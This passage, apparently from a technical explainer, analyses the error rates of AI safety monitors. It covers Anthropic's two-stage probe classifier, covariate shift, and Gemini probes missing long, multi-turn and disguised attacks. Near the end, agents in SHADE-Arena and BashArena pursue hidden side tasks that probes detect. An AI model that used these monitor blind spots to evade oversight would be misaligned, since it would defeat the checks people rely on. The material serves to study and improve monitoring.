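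The cap does not limit the miss rate. Tong and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can show that the miss rate is close to the lowest possible. Measuring it requires labelled harmful cases from real traffic, which are scarce. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended traffic.

A developer with enough harmful examples can cap the miss rate instead. Tong and colleagues do this to forecast state-led mass killings from data with 60 positive cases among 6,365 observations. They suggest that capping the miss rate at 20%, with 90% confidence, would be reasonable for researchers who can accept false alarms in up to 40% of negative cases.

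Holding one error rate fixed also makes it easier to compare monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports miss rates and false alarm rates separately for language models used as monitors, and the models that miss more often tend to raise fewer false alarms. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flag benign behaviour, while two Llama 3.1 models flag a lot of it. Part of the difference may come from the threshold each model applies rather than how well it distinguishes misbehaviour from benign behaviour.

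Choosing a threshold after training does not change the score. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) builds the cap on the false positive rate into training, with a convex surrogate in place of the 0-1 loss. Since a suitably scaled surrogate is never below the 0-1 loss, capping the surrogate risk for benign cases also caps the false positive rate, which usually falls below the cap. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) proves that for some sets $H$, no method can guarantee approaching the lowest miss rate in $H$ faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, while other sets allow faster rates.

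A typical developer has plenty of benign traffic and many synthetic harmful prompts, but only a few real harmful prompts. Statisticians have studied a close analogue in outlier detection, where abnormal cases from the population of interest are rare but more are available from a related population. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) derives a limit on what any method can achieve, given the sample sizes and a measure of how much the two abnormal populations differ. In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) give a practical algorithm with guarantees for a range of such differences. Their neural-network versions did better than transfer methods adapted from balanced classification. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers the harder case where the benign population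 changes too.

### A two-stage monitor in production

Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction reaches a very low flag rate by using two thresholds. In the design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its response. If the score passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The final score combines both:

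$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An unnecessary escalation only uses some extra computing, so $c$ is low at the first stage and the probe can escalate freely. The second threshold has to be stricter because an unnecessary refusal leaves a user without an answer.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage did not flag about 99 in 100 escalated exchanges. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those flags could be correct, and at least four in five would be false alarms. That precision is low, but far better than one in 106.

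Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system, a drop of 87%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) and is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's summary of the first system describes the increase as not statistically significant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design on production traffic, where the new system's improvement over it is much smaller.

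| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, though two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The extra computing fell by a larger proportion, according to Anthropic, from 23.7% of the compute needed to run the model to about 1%.

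Most of the saving from the third row to the fourth comes from using a probe instead of a small language model to screen all traffic. The language model accounted for 77% of the system's cost, and the second stage, which handled about 10% of traffic, accounted for the rest. A probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost. Removing the 77% and cutting escalations from 10% to 5.5% would leave about an eighth of the cost, which matches the measured reduction.

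The final system also had the lowest rate of serious failures in testing, with one in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version without a probe. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A two-stage system can also miss harm at either stage. An exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the second classifier, so the probe's miss rate is a lower limit on the miss rate of the whole system. False alarms may be more common for some users than for others. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on its own, it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so even if the refusal rate is 0.05% across all traffic, it could be considerably higher for chemists and biologists.

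## Same kinds of input in different proportions

Suppose that ambiguous type B exchanges in the three-type example grow from 30% to 80% of traffic, while types A and C shrink to 10% each. If 40% of type B exchanges are still harmful, this is covariate shift, because the frequencies of the inputs differ between the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$ but $\eta(x)$ stays the same. In practice, $\eta$ usually changes too. If the new traffic comes from chemists, for example, type B exchanges are probably less likely to be harmful than before.

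Under pure covariate shift, a bound on excess error for $P$ implies a bound for $Q$, as long as every kind of input in $Q$ also occurs in $P$.

### Carrying the bound over to new traffic

The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times as common an input is in $Q$ as in $P$. Let $K$ be its largest value. Let $r(x)$ be the excess error at a single input, which is $|2\eta(x)-1|$ if the monitor's decision differs from the best rule's and zero otherwise. It depends only on $\eta$ and the monitor, so it is the same in both populations, and it is never negative. Therefore

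$$R_Q(f) - R_Q^* = \mathbb{E}_Q[r] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \le K\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] = K\,\big(R_P(f) - R_P^*\big).$$

The excess surrogate loss at an input is also never negative, so the excess surrogate risk on $Q$ is at most $K$ times its value $e$ on $P$. A developer can use $e$ to bound the excess error on $Q$ in two ways. Converting $e$ to a bound on the excess error on $P$ and then multiplying by $K$ gives $K\psi^{-1}(e)$. Multiplying $e$ by $K$ first and then converting gives $\psi^{-1}(Ke)$.

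Converting last never gives a looser bound. Since $\psi$ is convex, $\psi(0)=0$ and $K$ is at least 1, $\psi(Kt) \ge K\psi(t)$ for every $t$. Setting $t = \psi^{-1}(e)$ gives $\psi^{-1}(Ke) \le K\psi^{-1}(e)$. The two bounds are equal for the hinge loss, whose transform is linear. For the logistic loss they are $\sqrt{2Ke}$ and $K\sqrt{2e}$, so converting last gives a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The bound on cost-weighted regret from the previous section likewise becomes $\sqrt{Ke/2}$ at every threshold.

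A few unusual inputs can make $K$ very large, but the logistic loss also allows a bound that uses the average of $w^2$ over $P$. If $s(x)$ is the excess logistic loss at an input, then $r(x) \le \sqrt{2s(x)}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[w\sqrt{2s}\,\big] \le \sqrt{2e\;\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}.$$

The average of $w^2$ is never larger than $K$ and can be finite when $K$ is infinite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in training but have density $-\ln x$ in deployment. Here $w$ grows without limit near zero, but the average of $w^2$ is 2, so the bound on excess error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

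If $Q$ contains inputs that $P$ never produces, none of these bounds apply.

### The three-type example with new proportions

The monitor and its scores are unchanged in this table.

| Type | Frequency in $P$ | Frequency in $Q$ | $w$ | Monitor's error on $Q$ | Lowest possible on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
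| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The excess error rises from 0.06 to 0.16, a factor of $K = 2.67$. This is the most the bound allows, because all of the excess comes from type B, where the ratio is highest.

The bounds that start from the surrogate loss are looser. With $e = 0.048$ nats, converting first gives a bound of 0.83 and converting last gives 0.51. Using the average of $w^2$, which is 2.2, lowers the bound to 0.46. The hinge loss of the same scores gives a bound of 0.27.

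The excess logistic risk falls from 0.048 to 0.043, while the excess error nearly triples. This happens because type A, where the monitor's probabilities were furthest off, is now rare, and type B, the only type on which it makes the wrong decision, is now common.

After the shift, the monitor's total error rises from 21% to 49%. The Bayes risk accounts for 18 of those 28 percentage points, because most of the traffic is now ambiguous. Even a perfectly trained monitor would be wrong 33% of the time. The calibration bound doesn't reflect this rise in the Bayes risk, because it covers only the excess error. The monitor is now worse than one that never flags anything, which would be wrong 41% of the time. Its false positive rate has risen from 29% to 83%, so a cap on false positives that held for the old traffic no longer protects users.

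A developer who knows $K$ can bound the total error more crudely by multiplying the measured error on $P$ by $K$, which gives 0.56 here. But a sample can't establish $K$ without further assumptions. An input that appears once in a million exchanges in $P$ could be a thousand times as common in $Q$ and still be missing from every sample the developer has.

### Importance weighting

The usual remedy is to multiply each training case's loss by $w(x)$, so that training counts each input as often as it will occur in deployment. If $C_\eta$ is again the expected surrogate loss at an input, then

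$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\varphi(Yf(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,C_{\eta(X)}(f(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[C_{\eta(X)}(f(X))\big].$$

The last expression is the surrogate risk on $Q$ because $\eta$ is the same in both populations. Minimising the weighted loss on labelled cases from $P$ therefore targets the surrogate risk on $Q$ without needing labels from $Q$.

Weighting makes the average noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the sample size by the average of $w^2$. In the example that average is 2.2, so 10,000 labelled exchanges from $P$ are about as informative as 4,500 from $Q$.

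Weighting can also waste data on changes that have nothing to do with harm. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shift in an irrelevant feature changes the weights and can add noise even when the developer knows the ratio exactly. Suppose the share of Spanish exchanges also grows from 10% to 50%, and language is unrelated to type or harm. Weighting for language then corrects nothing and divides the effective sample by a further 2.8, leaving about 1,600 of the 10,000 exchanges.

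Weighting towards real traffic can defeat the purpose of a balanced training set. If the input fully determines the label, moving from a balanced set to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a covariate shift. The ratio is about 2 for benign prompts and 0.0002 for harmful ones. Although $K$ is only about 2, importance weighting would give each benign prompt 9,999 times the weight of a harmful one. A developer who worries about missed harm would have to add cost weights to counteract this.

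### When weighting is unnecessary

The best score at an input depends only on $\eta(x)$, which covariate shift does not change. If training can set the score at each input freely, weighting doesn't change the best scores. Weighting matters when no function in $H$ gives the best score at every input, because the weights then determine which inputs get scores closer to their best.

A coarser monitor might have to give types B and C the same score. In $P$, 60% of these exchanges are harmful, so with ordinary training the monitor flags them all, and its error on $Q$ is 49%. Weighted training counts each type B exchange 2.67 times and each type C exchange 0.5 times. The weighted harmful share is 46%, so the monitor lets them all pass, and its error on $Q$ drops to 41%.

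Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, make the distinction precise for models with a fixed number of parameters, including logistic regression. When the model is well-specified, meaning that some choice of parameters gives the true probabilities, they prove that no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. With enough data, its excess logistic risk on $Q$ is at most a constant times

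$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_Q\,\mathcal I_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal I_P$ and $\mathcal I_Q$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each population determine the parameters. For a model with a free score for each of the three types, the trace is the sum of the density ratios, 3.37, compared with 3 when nothing shifts. The new proportions thus make learning only about 12% harder, even though the largest ratio is 2.67. The result doesn't need $K$ to be finite.

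Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the ratio is bounded. They argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. That argument is weaker for a linear probe on one layer, which may well have to fit some inputs less accurately to fit others better.

### When weighting has little effect

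A flexible network can avoid the compromise in a less helpful way, by fitting every training label. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influence a deep network early in training but matter less as training continues, if the network can separate the training data. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, larger scores push all the losses towards zero regardless of their weights. In the simplest linear models, gradient descent then settles on the same boundary whatever the weights are.

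Two common training techniques, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton found this remedy unsatisfactory because a developer has no way to know how large a penalty gives the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained theoretically why the effect fades, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

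Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why early stopping helps, and their results are consistent with the earlier finding. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the standard loss, the network learned to tell the two rare classes apart only at around step 183. With weights that favoured the rare classes, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution. Their weights depend on the class rather than on $q/p$, but Byrd and Lipton's observation applies to importance weights in general.

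A linear probe trained on fewer examples than it has coordinates, with no penalty on large coefficients, can usually fit every label, so the importance weights eventually stop mattering here too. They keep their influence if the examples outnumber the coordinates and no linear score fits every label, or if the developer penalises large coefficients, as ordinary logistic regression usually does.

### Why the ratio is hard to estimate

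In the three-type example, a developer could find $w$ by counting. Counting doesn't work for real prompts because hardly any long prompt occurs twice, so the developer has to estimate the ratio from features such as text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) or the monitored model's activations.

A standard method trains a second classifier to predict whether an unlabelled input came from $P$ or $Q$. With equal numbers of inputs from each, the estimated ratio is the classifier's odds, the probability that the input came from $Q$ divided by the probability that it came from $P$. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), this method is sensitive to the classifier's probability calibration and can give highly variable weights when the populations overlap little. A small error in a probability near 1 causes a large error in the odds. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99,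 while 0.999 gives 999.

With too few examples, the estimated ratios can be arbitrarily wrong. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves of unit variance centred at $m$ and $-m$. The true log-ratio is a line of slope $2m$, but if the two samples do not overlap, logistic regression drives the slope towards infinity. When activation coordinates outnumber the sampled inputs, an unpenalised fit can send every estimated ratio towards zero or infinity even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

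More data reduces the error slowly when the populations are far apart. In the experiments in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), the classifier method typically worked when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations (the average log-ratio) was below about 20 nats. Above that, it was often severely inaccurate, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The paper proposes breaking the gap into smaller steps. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, 2023) instead trains one classifier on several classes, including extra populations that overlap both $P$ and $Q$.

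Many small shifts can add up to such a gap. Suppose each of 100 independent yes-or-no features moves from 50% to 60%. The divergence is only 2 nats, but the average of $w^2$ is about 50 and the largest ratio is about 80 million. With 1,000 such features, the divergence is 20 nats and the average of $w^2$ is around $10^{17}$, so even the exact weights would be useless. The problem is less extreme for real activations because they are correlated.

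Reducing the number of dimensions before estimating the ratio can work when the populations are similar. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) compares language models on sets of exam questions, and uses principal component analysis to reduce the dimension of the question embeddings. Reweighted results from clinical-knowledge questions closely matched those computed directly on college-medicine questions. The embeddings of clinical-knowledge and medical-genetics questions differed much more, though a person might think those topics just as closely related.

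### Learning bounds with estimated weights

Jiao and colleagues build dimension reduction into training. Their method learns a small representation from labelled cases in $P$, estimates the density ratio within that representation, and then trains a weighted classifier with the logistic loss. They assume that the ratio is bounded above and below, and that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label. If the inputs have $p$ dimensions and the representation has $d$, then, ignoring logarithmic factors and with equal smoothness and sample sizes throughout, their bound on the excess logistic risk on $Q$ shrinks as

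$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the ideal score and log-ratio are. At $\beta = 1$ and $d = 8$, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as much data. Halving the resulting bound on excess error takes about a million times as much, because of the square root in the ψ-transform. With 4,096 dimensions in place of 8, even halving the bound on logistic risk would take $2^{4098}$ times as much data. These are worst-case upper bounds, and a method may do much better on a given problem. In tests on six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that used the representation, the weights or both.

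The assumption that the representation keeps everything relevant is strong, and it fails for the coarser monitor. If the representation merges types B and C, the merged type is 1.8 times as common in $Q$ as in $P$, so training gives both types a weight of 1.8. Their harmful share in the weighted training data remains 60%, and the monitor still flags every input of both types. Weighting worked earlier only because the ratio distinguished B from C even though the monitor couldn't. Jiao and colleagues' more general bound includes a term for this kind of mismatch, the average difference between $\eta$ in the two populations once the inputs are merged, which is 0.13 here.

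Another approach reduces the damage from a poor ratio estimate. A doubly robust method also uses a pilot model $g$, a preliminary estimate of the average label at each input. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a version for the squared loss that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i \in P}\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(g(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1m\sum_{j \in Q}(g(x_j)-f(x_j))^2,$$

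where $\hat w$ is the estimated ratio, $n$ counts labelled cases from $P$ and $m$ counts unlabelled cases from $Q$. The last sum trains $f$ to match the pilot on deployment inputs, and the weighted sum corrects for the pilot's mistakes. If the pilot is exactly right, the bracket's expected value doesn't depend on $f$, so errors in $\hat w$ have no systematic effect. If $\hat w$ is exactly right, the two terms containing $g$ cancel on average and leave the true risk on $Q$.

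The main bias term in their bound is therefore four times the product of the error of $\hat w$ and the error of $g$. If each error is 0.1, their product is 0.01, whereas the error of plain importance weighting depends on the full 0.1. Lee and Ma assume that the model class contains the true function. Under that assumption, Ge and colleagues found that unweighted training is already optimal for models with a fixed number of parameters. A restricted probe needs the correction more, but Lee and Ma's theorem does not cover it.

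The same idea can be used to estimate a monitor's performance on unlabelled traffic. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, study a score trained on cheap labels, with a small set of trusted labels from a different population. They tested their method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They trained the score on choices made by language models and estimated how well it predicted human choices in a later period.

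The corrected estimate of the AUROC was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. When the researchers revealed the human choices, two fitted versions of the score had AUROCs of 0.810 and 0.812, just below the interval and closer to the uncorrected estimate of about 0.797. This doesn't clearly show that the method failed, because the interval is for the ideal score that unlimited cheap labels would give, and the fitted scores used only a few thousand. On census data that the researchers sampled to create a shift, the correction moved the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, much closer to the measured value of 0.855.

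### Do the probabilities stay calibrated?

A monitor can lose its probability calibration under covariate shift even though each input is as likely to be harmful as before. The coarser monitor gives exchanges of types B and C a 60% chance of harm, which is correct on average in $P$, but only 46% of them are harmful in $Q$.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. Among inputs with the same predicted probability, the average of $\eta$ must be the same in $P$ and $Q$. A monitor that gives each type its own correct probability always satisfies the condition, because $\eta$ doesn't vary among inputs with the same prediction. The proportions can also change without harm if the differences happen to cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the centre of the inputs moves from −0.5 to +0.5, but the calibration error stays the same because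 both the prediction and $\eta$ are symmetric around zero.

A small excess logistic risk $e$ also limits the error of the probabilities on $Q$. By Zhang's inequality, their mean squared error is at most $Ke/2$. For the original three-type monitor, this limits the typical (root-mean-square) error to 0.25, and the actual value is 0.14.

Dong and colleagues turn their condition into an extra training loss that penalises differences between the two averages. This avoids density ratios but requires an estimate of $\eta$ at each input, which they get from another classifier trained on labelled data from $P$. The correction can go wrong on inputs for which that classifier had few training examples, and those may be the inputs that have become common in $Q$.

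A developer can also prepare for shifts before knowing what $Q$ will be. Multicalibration requires the gap between label and prediction to average out to nearly zero not only overall but also when multiplied by any function from a chosen family. Code the label as 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and let $\hat\eta(X)$ be the predicted probability. If the family includes the density ratio restricted to inputs with predicted probability $v$, then the condition covers

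$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\eta(X)=v\}\,(Y-\hat\eta(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat\eta(X)=v\}\,(Y-\hat\eta(X))\big],$$

so the monitor is calibrated on $Q$ as well. The coarser monitor fails this test with a value of −0.13, and no single probability for types B and C can pass it for both the old and the new proportions. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, study a procedure that repeatedly finds the function with the largest violation and adjusts the predictions to reduce it. They conclude that the benefit under covariate shift depends on how well the procedure's functions can represent the relevant density ratio. The developer doesn't have to estimate that ratio, but does have to choose functions that come close to it, such as indicators for the languages, topics and user groups whose shares are likely to change.

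## Inputs unlike those in training

Adding a type D to the three-type example shows how the previous section's bounds fail on inputs that $P$ never produces. Type D makes up 10% of $Q$ and is always harmful. Types A, B and C keep their old proportions within the other 90%. The monitor gives type D a score of −1, so it lets all of type D pass.

| Type | Frequency in $P$ | Frequency in $Q$ | $\eta$ | Score | Monitor's error on $Q$ | Lowest possible on $Q$ |
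|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | +2 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.289 | 0.135 |

Type D adds 0.1 to the error whatever the training loss is. Two monitors that give the same scores to types A, B and C have the same loss on $P$, even if one scores type D at −1 and the other at +1. A monitor with perfect scores on $P$ can therefore miss every type D exchange. The density ratio for type D is infinite, so no multiple of the loss on $P$ bounds the loss on $Q$.

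A linear probe's score on a new kind of input depends partly on accidents of training. If no training activation has any component along some direction, the labels don't constrain the probe's weight in that direction. Gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value, and a penalty on large weights pulls it towards zero. The score then comes from features the new input shares with the training inputs, which may include some that only happened to accompany harm.

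A crude bound survives. Let $u$ be the share of deployed traffic that $P$ never produces, and let $K$ be the largest density ratio among the other inputs. Then

$$R_Q(f) \le K\,R_P(f) + u.$$

In the example, $K$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.1, and the bound gives exactly 0.289. For real prompts, the developer has to decide what counts as new. Nearly every long prompt is literally new, which puts $u$ close to 1, so a useful bound has to compare the two populations more coarsely.

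### A bound for two populations

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, compare the populations only through the verdicts of classifiers in $H$. Their bound holds for every $f$ in $H$:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + D_H(P,Q) + \lambda,$$

where

$$D_H(P,Q) = \sup_{g,g'\in H}\big|\Pr_P(g \ne g') - \Pr_Q(g \ne g')\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in H}\big[R_P(g) + R_Q(g)\big].$$

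(They write the middle term as half of a distance that is twice as large.)

The first term is the error on the training population, the only term that a small surrogate loss controls. The second measures the difference between how often two classifiers disagree on $P$ and how often they disagree on $Q$, for the pair where this difference is largest. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can estimate this term from unlabelled traffic. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on the two populations that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

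To prove the bound, let $g$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on $Q$, either $g$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(g) + \Pr_Q(f \ne g)$. The probabilities of disagreement under $Q$ and $P$ differ by at most $D_H$. Whenever $f$ and $g$ disagree on $P$, exactly one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P(f \ne g) \le R_P(f) + R_P(g)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

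Suppose first that $H$ contains every possible rule for the four types. The largest gap in disagreement comes from two rules that differ only on type D, so $D_H$ is 0.1. The best rule for both populations passes A and B and flags C and D, which gives $\lambda = 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285$. The bound is then $0.21 + 0.1 + 0.285$, or about 0.60, roughly twice the true error. Most of the slack comes from $\lambda$, which includes the unavoidable errors once for each population.

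Suppose that every classifier in $H$ has to give type D and type A the same verdict. These classifiers can't separate the two populations as well, so $D_H$ falls to 0.05. But every sensible rule now passes type D, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.385 and the bound to about 0.65. A developer who watched only the middle term would conclude that the shift had become less serious.

Checking $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment. If type D were always harmless instead, $\lambda$ would be 0.285 and the monitor's error would be 0.189, but the unlabelled traffic, the training data and every score would be the same. In practice, developers assume $\lambda$ is small because they believe some classifier in $H$ captures harm in general. They may well be right, but the training data and unlabelled traffic can't confirm this belief.

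For probes, the middle term has the same weakness as an estimated density ratio. When coordinates outnumber unlabelled examples, a linear rule can usually separate the two samples, so the estimate of $D_H$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A later section covers bounds based on the disagreement of particular classifiers, which are less pessimistic than this worst case over all pairs of classifiers.

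### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A change in prompt length is an unusually clean example of a new kind of input, and Google DeepMind has measured its effect in detail. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They minimised cross-entropy on about 3,200 labelled prompts, nearly all short. They set each threshold using a weighted error that gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

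Every test set differed from the training and validation sets. For the ordinary short prompts, the researchers trained on traffic from one Google product and took the validation and test prompts from another, using only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for the test. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks all had fewer than 10,000.

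| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
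| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean linear probe missed about one in seven short attacks and almost all long ones. If 100 tokens carry the harmful request, they make up 1/11 of the average in a prompt of 1,100 tokens, but only about 1/9,000 in a prompt of about 900,000 tokens.

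An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a token's weight grows exponentially with a learned attention score. This helps less on long inputs. For the 100 tokens to hold half of the total weight, their attention score must exceed that of the others by 2.3 when there are 1,000 others, and by 9.1 when there are 900,000. Training on short prompts does little to produce the larger gap. In the researchers' own figures, attention probes raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 87.9% of attacks, which contradicts their statement that the probes trigger too often on such inputs.

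Taking a maximum over tokens removes the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 9% of the time. The moving-average rule that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced is of this kind. It caught nearly all long attacks here but also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

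The direct remedy is to add the new inputs to the training set. Adding long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out.

The alternative was a better architecture, such as the rolling attention probe, which computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. A short harmful passage can fill a window, and one odd token is less likely to dominate it. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks after training only on short inputs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that missed 4.8%. After removing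 prompts that overlapped with the training data, the researchers had at most 436 long attacks to test on, which is too few to rank these probes reliably.

Neither result shows that a probe can handle a shift nobody anticipated. The researchers designed the new architectures with long inputs in mind. They also excluded only jailbreaks and ordinary long traffic from AlphaEvolve's target, which suggests that errors on long attacks helped to choose between designs. The rolling attention probe still performed poorly on some other shifts. It missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of a newly generated set of disguised attacks, compared with 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks. It also flagged 11.5% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations.

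Validation data helped little in choosing between probes for these tests. The researchers trained each architecture from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. For the median architecture, its weighted test error was 0.003 lower than that of the probe with the median validation loss. A probe from another starting point often did much better on the test. Changing the architecture had a far larger effect, lowering the same error from 0.064 for the mean linear probe to 0.025 for the best design.

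The ranking of architectures depended on the shift. The plain attention probe was one of the best on public datasets where training and test cases came from the same population, so a developer with no long prompts to test on would have had good reason to choose it.

Larger classifiers can fail in the same way. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, to classify the inputs, it missed 55% of long attacks and 11% of short ones.

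### Probes that transferred to new settings

Some probes do work on data very different from their training set. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise interactions that could lead to significant harm. The probes generalised well to real-world datasets and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. The rolling window in the Gemini probes comes from this work.

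*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, on deception, that uses a collection of 163,016 transcripts. Half of them contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript. The transcripts fall into 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Most families start from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately, and a reply that is either true or false. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

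The researchers then applied the probes to AI agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of test environments. In these, an agent carries out an ordinary task for a user, and in some runs it is also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for or, in BashArena, whether it had worked towards a hidden side task. They then took the probe's score for the answer "No" and subtracted its score for "Yes".

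The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. At a false positive rate of 1% per step on SHADE-Arena, the best probe flagged 73.0% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards for Qwen3.5-397B, 64.5% for Kimi K3 and 45.6% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test episodes to set the thresholds that gave this false positive rate. These percentages therefore measure how well the scores separate the steps, and a threshold chosen beforehand might do much worse.

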